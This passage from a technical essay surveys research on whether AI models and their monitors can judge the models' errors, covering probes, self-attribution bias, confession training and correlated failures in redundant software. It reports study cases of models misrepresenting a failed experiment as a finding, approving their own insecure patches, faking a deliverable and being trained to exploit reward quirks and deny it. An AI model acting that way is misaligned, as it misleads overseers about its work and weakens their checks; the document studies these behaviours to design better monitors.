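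In mathematics the self-probe had no advantage even where the models differed, and on GSM1K the outside probes were often better. This is probably because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on the problem, which every model is given, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model learned in training. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions the self-probe's advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, as expected if it came from retrieving a memory.

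Much of what the probes detect is available to anyone, even on factual questions. The team reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses". On the factual datasets, probes on this stripped text kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, apparently because obscure names are a good predictor of a model's failure.

Comparing the probes only on questions where one model is right and the other wrong is somewhat unfair to the outside probe. If Qwen's states contain information about whether Qwen is right, that information helps to predict whether Llama is right on most questions, but makes the prediction worse on these. Part of the gap may come from this effect. That part would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, since Qwen's states would contain information specific to Qwen, but the gap would overstate how much Llama's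 self-probe gains from Llama's own states.

An engineer also cannot apply the self-probe only to the questions where it has the advantage, because identifying them requires knowing the right answers. Running both models shows where their answers differ, but both answers may be wrong. The overall gain from privileged knowledge is therefore much closer to the gain on the full test sets, which was too small to detect reliably.

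### What models can report about themselves

A probe needs access to a model's internal states, which companies often withhold. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) instead asked 20 models from seven developers, before they tried each question, whether they could answer it. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions came from six benchmarks.

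For a closer look, they chose one or two models with typical results on each benchmark and asked each the same thing 20 times. The share of "yes" answers served as the model's confidence. They compared it with the average of single answers from all the models, and with a crude classifier that looked at the question and counted features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as its length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The scores are AUROCs for predicting whether the model would succeed:

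| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | All models' average | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
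| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven cases and nearly tied in the other. For the same number of queries, an engineer would usually have learned more from querying 20 models once each than from querying the model itself 20 times. This doesn't prove that a model has no private information, because averaging many estimates tends to cancel out their individual errors.

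Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. If self-assessments reflected each model's particular strengths, then when one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it couldn't, the first should usually have done better. This was barely true, and on every benchmark but one the effect disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

The exception was MATH, where models trained to reason at length often solved the problem while considering whether they could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a related possibility, self-simulation, in which a model works out the answer it would give and then uses that answer to determine the property in question. Solving the problem first can make the confidence estimate more useful, but producing the estimate then takes about as much computation as producing the answer.

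The average forecast of many models also has limits, because it is least informative on contested questions, where a monitor would be most useful. On SQuAD, the correlation between the models' average forecast for a question and their average success on it was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same forecast.

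Song and colleagues asked models about their sampling temperature rather than their correctness. Temperature is the T in the softmax formula, and here it controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then label their own temperature as high or low. The label was nearly always "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting.

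In a second experiment, other models guessed the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. The models' reports of their own temperature were no more accurate than these guesses, and neither was better than chance. This demonstrates that a plausible self-report can rest entirely on the visible text. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can judge its own correctness, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network may have no internal trace of it to report.

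Training models to describe their own behaviour has produced conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute over an earlier finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. In a newer test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by the model itself.

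### A probe is not the model's own verdict

A probe and a stated confidence both draw on the model, but the probe is a separate component. Engineers train it on the model's past results, and the model cannot set the probe's output. Evidence that internal states contain information about errors therefore supports giving a monitor access to those states, but it does not support trusting the model's stated confidence.

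Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, compared the two approaches on six small models. They asked each model for its confidence in the answer it had just given, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also trained classifiers on its internals. The most successful kind translated each layer's state into a provisional guess at the next word and measured, among other things, how uncertain that guess was. These classifiers were random forests, not linear probes. The AUROCs were:

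| Model | TriviaQA, asking | TriviaQA, internals | MMLU, asking | MMLU, internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.590 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.512 | 0.847 | 0.501 | 0.771 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.560 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.557 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.562 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.629 | 0.711 |

Classifiers using the models' internals did better than the models' stated confidence in every comparison, though the two were almost level for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Gemma's stated confidence also came close on TriviaQA (0.742) when the model was not shown its answer as it was asked how confident it was. The classifiers were trained on thousands of the model's graded answers, while the models had no such training in stating confidence. Some of the gap may therefore come from training rather than from a difference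 between the information a model contains and what it reports.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in mathematics. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's finished solutions, trained on 100 problems, reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 others, compared with 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. Results varied between models, and the probe scored only 0.737 on Qwen2.5-7B.

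Yuan and colleagues' result need not contradict the finding that models have no privileged knowledge in mathematics, because the two studies tested different things. Yuan and colleagues did not train a probe on a second model's states, so an outsider that read the same solutions might do as well. Their probes also read the finished solution, while those of Ashuach and colleagues read only the question.

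Whether the information is privileged may not matter much for a monitor. The model computes its internal states anyway, so reading them with a linear probe takes almost no extra computation, whereas an outside probe has to run a second model on every question. The linear probe may therefore still be the better choice even if it is only as accurate as the outside probe.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) points out that a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead be detecting answers the model believes, because a model's opinion of its answer usually matches the truth. To separate the two, Lu collected cases in which four models of up to 14 billion parameters confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one, such as 14 × 14 = 197.

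Lu then trained simple linear detectors of correctness on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and the other way round. In all eight comparisons, the detectors tended to rank wrong answers that the model had rated as correct above right answers that it had rated as incorrect. Lu deliberately selected cases where the model's ratings conflicted with the truth, so the result doesn't mean that such detectors are usually wrong. But on a new subject, a detector may repeat the model's mistake when an independent check would be most useful.

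A probe can also detect an error without predicting its consequences. Goel and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. In every model they tested, a linear probe recognised the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Engineers therefore have to test a probe on the failures that matter, not just on the fault it learned to recognise.

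### How far the results reach

The direct evidence for privileged knowledge comes from small models. When Ashuach and colleagues repeated their test on the larger Qwen-3-32B, its self-probe had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA where the models differed, but none on Mintaka. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on models of up to 72 billion parameters. The probe for the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.977, but only in cross-validation on 100 problems.

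The evidence on frontier models comes from their stated confidence, which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. The average AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects, at 0.750. But without a comparison to an outside predictor, this result can't distinguish self-knowledge from a general sense of which questions are hard.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes this comparison using models that include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models predicted rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given subject if a user objected. Even when they saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead. A model's predictions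 about itself matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

Of the nine evaluations, the one closest to the question of correctness measured the models' accuracy in different academic subjects. The models' predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, while the average accuracy of the other models in each subject had a correlation of 0.83. The higher correlation again reflects agreement, since models mostly do badly in the same subjects, and it leaves little room for information that only the model itself has.

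The frontier models' descriptions of themselves were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference in correlation was 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. The test also measures descriptions of average behaviour, so a model could do poorly on it and still have some information about whether a particular answer is right. Frontier models may hold such information internally without reporting it, as smaller ones seem to.

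All of these experiments used language models, but both patterns plausibly occur in pedestrian detectors too. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van is hard for any detector to spot, much as a difficult equation is hard for any language model, and an outsider could recognise the difficulty. Whether a detector can spot a road worker in reflective clothing may depend on its training data, as a language model's factual recall does. Testing this would take two detectors with different training data, a probe on each, and enough images on which one succeeds and the other fails.

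## Whether a model judges its own output fairly

A model may contain information about its errors and still rate its own work too generously. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. It may have been unable to recognise the mistake, or it may have missed it only because the experiment was its own. A model that can't recognise a mistake needs more information or a better checker. If it is biased in its own favour, changing how it is asked or trained may be enough.

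Some biases do little harm. If a model adds two points out of ten to every rating of its own work, good work still ranks above bad work, the AUROC stays the same, and an engineer can subtract the two points. If the model instead adds four points to the ratings of its bad work and none to those of its good work, the ratings overlap and rescaling cannot separate them.

### The same patch in two contexts

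Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) solves the problem. The team chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote patches and rated their correctness out of ten in three set-ups:

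- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins with a message from the user that contains the patch.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it within a single response.
- **Previous turn:** the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the patch was in the same turn as the rating, and to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn. The chance that a failing patch outranked a passing one therefore rose from about 1% to 11% and 8%, respectively. GPT-5 wrote and judged the patches in all three cases, so only the patch's position in the conversation can explain the difference. The bias was harmful because it raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones.

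The conversation format alone did not cause the fall in AUROC. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, as if it had written them, the AUROC was still 0.99. The bias appeared only when a model judged its own work in a conversation that presented the work as its own.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that only reads the code. Kaddour and colleagues also had fresh instances of a model review that model's finished code and found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, though the programming tasks and most of the models were different. Khullar and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about the effect of context than about how well a model can review code.

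The bias also affected judgements of risk. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

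Merely telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues varied whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten across these versions. Deleting the author's name from a follow-up question is therefore unlikely to help much. The team also found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated risky code did not consistently reduce the bias.

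Naming the model matters more when it predicts its own behaviour than when it judges a finished piece of work. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in various harmful ways, and how often AI agents in general would. The predicted rates were 0.15 lower on average when the question was about the model itself. Asking about agents in general removed much of this favourable bias, and the answers predicted the model's own behaviour at least as accurately.

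Self-attribution bias is not universal either. In a test on essays the models had not written, seven of ten models were harsher on average when the conversation presented an essay as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. All experiments used short conversations, so the size of the bias in an agent that has been working for hours is unknown.

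### What a fresh context can fix

An engineer can remove much of the bias without a second model by asking for the rating in a fresh context. This takes some extra computation, because the model has to process the material again, whereas with a follow-up question it can reuse what it has already computed about the conversation. Khullar and colleagues mention this reuse as one reason developers may be tempted to use follow-up questions.

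How much a fresh context improves an actual review is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors the model reported.

| Review | F1 | Share of planted errors found |
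|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, finished work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh context, with the original instructions | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, but not significantly better than a single review. An earlier version of the paper had reported an advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

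Song's test may understate the benefit of a fresh reviewer, because Song planted the errors instead of using ones the model had made. But the fresh reviewer still missed almost three quarters of them, so lack of ability was a bigger problem here than bias. Song also cites Tsui's tests of 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%.

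Seeing a failed attempt can also make a repair harder. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models solved fewer problems when they could see their failed program than when they started over, a drop of 6.1 percentage points. Adding solutions to other problems did not lower the rate, so the prompt's length did not explain the drop. The effect disappeared in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show that authorship mattered, since another programmer's failed attempt at the same problem might have been just as distracting.

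A fair review helps only if the model acts on it. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 that had a subagent review its research paper. The subagent never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, although it was milder than the human experts, who rejected the work outright. The agents in the study also consulted several outside review tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited it in their final reports.

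Self-attribution bias also makes ordinary tests of a monitor misleading. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of outputs from other models or people, where the bias is often weak or absent. Suppose a reviewing model rates 950 of 1,000 faulty patches by other authors below 5, and the developer sets the system to reject anything below 5. In use, the model reviews its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them and rates the faulty ones two points higher. If 200 of the 950 had ratings of 3 or more, equivalent patches by the model now pass, and the system rejects 75% of faulty patches instead of 95%. To find this out before deployment, the developer has to test the model on work it has just produced, in the format the finished system will use.

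### Preferring one's own text

Researchers had already found a related bias called self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models and people. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 which of two summaries of a news article was better, when one of the two was the model's own. All three favoured their own. The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

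The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, and self-preference rose and fell with that ability. This suggests that the models favoured a text because they recognised it as their own, though Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation alone doesn't prove it. The team also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one set of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

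A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Tests of self-preference compare two texts, so researchers have to separate bias from quality. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two ratings of the same text, so its quality doesn't differ between them.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. It examined cases in which either the judge or a rival model was right, but not both. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the rival's was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because Qwen was seldom the one that was wrong, but a monitor matters most in those rare cases.

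Chen and colleagues also found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference, which at first seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues. The results probably differ because reworking a maths problem can uncover an error the judge had missed. The models in Khullar and colleagues' tests could often detect the fault when they saw the work in a fresh context, so more reasoning helped less.

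Much of the 86% may also reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism. A model that has solved a problem wrongly will probably accept a similar wrong solution from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using answers from similarly capable models as a baseline. On the same maths test, the correction reduced Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0% and removed nearly all of the average self-preference across 11 models. But on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, seven of the 11 still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

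A model can also seem to recognise its own output when it is relying on another cue. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models which of two programs was their own, and most picked the longer one. Models that write long programs therefore appeared to recognise themselves, while models that write short ones scored well below chance. An earlier version of the prompt listed the authors in the same order as the programs, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from that alone.

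The direction of the bias varies too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured it in 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three did neither. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most self-favouring, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most self-critical. A developer therefore has to measure the bias in each model, rather than subtract the same amount from every model's scores for its own output.

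A model that rates its own work too highly may not be favouring itself, because AI judges can be too lenient towards AI work in general. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate on freelance projects almost three times too high, and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the test, blamed the judge's inability to inspect the files in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see its flaws.

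### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Training can make a model's answers sound too confident, regardless of the conversation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep stating falsehoods confidently because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

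The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. With a penalty of k points, the average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 80% confidence, an answer earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but this is a slip, since their own formula gives 3.)

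The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 25% chance on the other 40. The cautious model answers only the first 60, and the other answers everything:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 67 |
| Wrong | 3 | 33 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 57 | 67 |
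| Score with a penalty of 3 | 48 | −32 |

Both models contain the same information about their own reliability, but only one uses it. A company that chooses the higher scorer on the usual test will pick the model that never expresses uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

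They also want each question to state the confidence threshold, because the right penalty depends on the use. In the factory where a missed defect costs €200 and an inspection €2, the model should answer only above 99% confidence, and the matching penalty is 99 points. Someone looking for ideas may accept a threshold of 50%. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can learn to serve both uses.

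The argument identifies the behaviour that scores best, but training doesn't always produce that behaviour. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward was one point for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. On its own, that rule makes never answering the best strategy. But Qwen3-8B still answered 45% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test, after training with it.

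The new reward changed behaviour a great deal, mostly for the better. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on PopQA, and 22.3% of its answers were right. Afterwards, 40.2% of its answers were right, because it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The number of right answers fell by less than 15%, while wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about a quarter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

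These results weaken the case against self-assessment, since they suggest that some overconfidence comes from how models are scored and that developers can remove it through training. The same applies to other kinds of models. A team that selects pedestrian detectors by accuracy alone, for example, gives no credit for signalling uncertainty when it is warranted.

### Confessions

Abstention applies only before a model answers. If one score covers both the task and the model's report on the task, a model that has taken a shortcut also has an incentive to hide it, because reporting the shortcut would lower the score.

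The best reply to the incentive argument is OpenAI's research on "confessions" (Joglekar et al., 2025), summarised in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026). After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on its own conduct. Training rewards the report for honesty, separately from the task. For example, a model that cheated on a programming test keeps its task reward if it admits cheating, and receives a higher reward for an honest report than for a denial.

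OpenAI found low rates of false negatives, meaning confessions that failed to mention misbehaviour that had occurred. These are the most important errors for a monitor to avoid, but an engineer also needs to measure how often the model confesses to misbehaviour that did not occur, because a model that confessed to cheating every time would have no false negatives and still be useless as a monitor.

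Confessions separate the two concerns in training, where the answer and the report get different rewards, but not in architecture, because the same weights produce both. Dietz and colleagues point out that training for honest reports could therefore make the model worse at its tasks. The confession also follows the model's own answer in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues cite confessions as an example of a format that implies the model wrote what it is judging. Their experiments do not show whether training for honesty overcomes the bias. The method also still needs an outside judge during training, because the honesty reward has to come from something that can tell a true confession from a false one.

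Dietz and colleagues separate the reviewer further from the model that answers. They train the reviewer as an adapter, a small set of additional weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it can't affect the answers. The software then switches the adapter on, and the modified model reviews the answer.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system, such as a preference for texts that mention the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. Half of the responses under review exploited a quirk and half were clean:

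| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The model's own score of 0% is unsurprising because it was trained to deny everything. The comparison with ordinary Llama is more informative, because an outside model has no information about which quirks the researchers invented. The adapted model's written reviews often named the quirk it had exploited. However, ordinary Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer, which may explain part of the gap. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts.

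The most accurate version kept the adapter on while the model reread the whole exchange. Restricting the adapter to the internal states the model had produced while answering lowered overall accuracy from 96% to between 85% and 87%. The best reviewer was therefore a modified copy of the model, with the same underlying weights, rereading the text.

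## Whether the model and its monitor fail together

A model that reviews its own work uses the same weights twice, so it can easily repeat a mistake. But separate parts can fail together too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate parts fail at the same time for the same reason. Mud on the camera that SMIRK's two networks share could cause one.

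The case for a separate monitor depends on the monitor working when the model has failed. If the two fail independently, a monitor that is wrong on 1% of all inputs is also wrong on 1% of the inputs on which the model fails. Otherwise, it could be wrong on any share of those inputs, up to 100%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million.

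Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile defence system, which decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with a trusted program's.

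Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Another program from Virginia failed only 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs also failed on all 71 of those tests.

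About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson think some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

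The programmers were mostly inexperienced, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures. In many cases, two programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

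The agents' most common mistake was also geometric. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they are nearly in line.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average for groups of three would have been below one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting therefore works well against a mistake that only one program makes, but it can't correct one that most of the programs share.

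### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why separately written programs might fail together. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. The share of their programs that would fail on an input x, written θ(x), measures how hard that input is.

Suppose a company picks two programmers at random and keeps them apart. On any particular input x, their programs fail independently, and the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

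P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, so assuming independence can only make the pair look too good.

For example, suppose that a program has a 0.001 chance of failing on 90% of inputs and a 0.1 chance on the other 10%:

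- The average chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.
- Independence predicts joint failures at a rate of 0.0109², or about 0.00012.
- The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010, which is some eight times as high.

When one program fails, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 1.1% to 9.2%, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. Hard inputs are 10% of the total but cause 92% of the failures.

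The same arithmetic applies if the second program is a monitor that finds the same inputs hard. It would be right on 98.9% of random inputs but would catch only 90.8% of the first program's failures.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that separately developed systems fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is implausible for almost any real task. A pedestrian in the dark is harder for a camera to detect than one at noon, no matter who trained the detector. Two detectors will therefore tend to miss the same pedestrians even if their developers shared no code or data.

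### Making different inputs hard

The calculation assumes that the same inputs are hard for both programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. If developers build the two parts by deliberately different methods, A and B, each method has its own measure of difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

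The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, both methods fail together less often than independence predicts.

The invented figures below compare two possible monitors for a camera-based detector. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but it can miss a narrow obstacle that falls between its laser points.

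| Conditions | Share of inputs | Detector fails | Second camera system fails | Lidar monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Darkness | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Narrow obstacle | 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The detector, the second camera system and the lidar monitor each fail on 1.09% of inputs overall, so an ordinary accuracy test would score them equally. But the detector and the second camera system fail together on about 0.10% of inputs, while the detector and the lidar monitor fail together on about 0.002%, one sixth of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

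This advantage is fragile. Suppose 1% of the inputs change from ordinary conditions to dense fog, where the detector and the lidar monitor each have a 0.1 chance of failing. Their joint failure rate rises nearly sixfold, to about 0.00012, and most of the joint failures occur in fog.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, says that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's data. The weaker conclusion is more useful in practice. With equally reliable parts, deliberate differences should do better than differences left to chance, because the inputs that are hard for one method will hardly ever be exactly the ones that are hard for another.

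The model and its monitor still have to be about equally reliable. A monitor built with a very different method may be so poor that it fails on the hard inputs more often than a second copy of the better method would.

### When training makes the monitor less effective

Each time developers retrain a learned component, the inputs on which it fails change. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied how this affects a monitor that stays the same. They found no earlier research on the question.

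Their simulated car had a controller and a monitor that used different sensors and methods. The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor used ordinary software to track obstacles with lidar, and it braked if the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed. The team saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

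In each test, the controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the team recorded its actions. They then replayed the trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. Monitor coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented.

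In the default traffic, with 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

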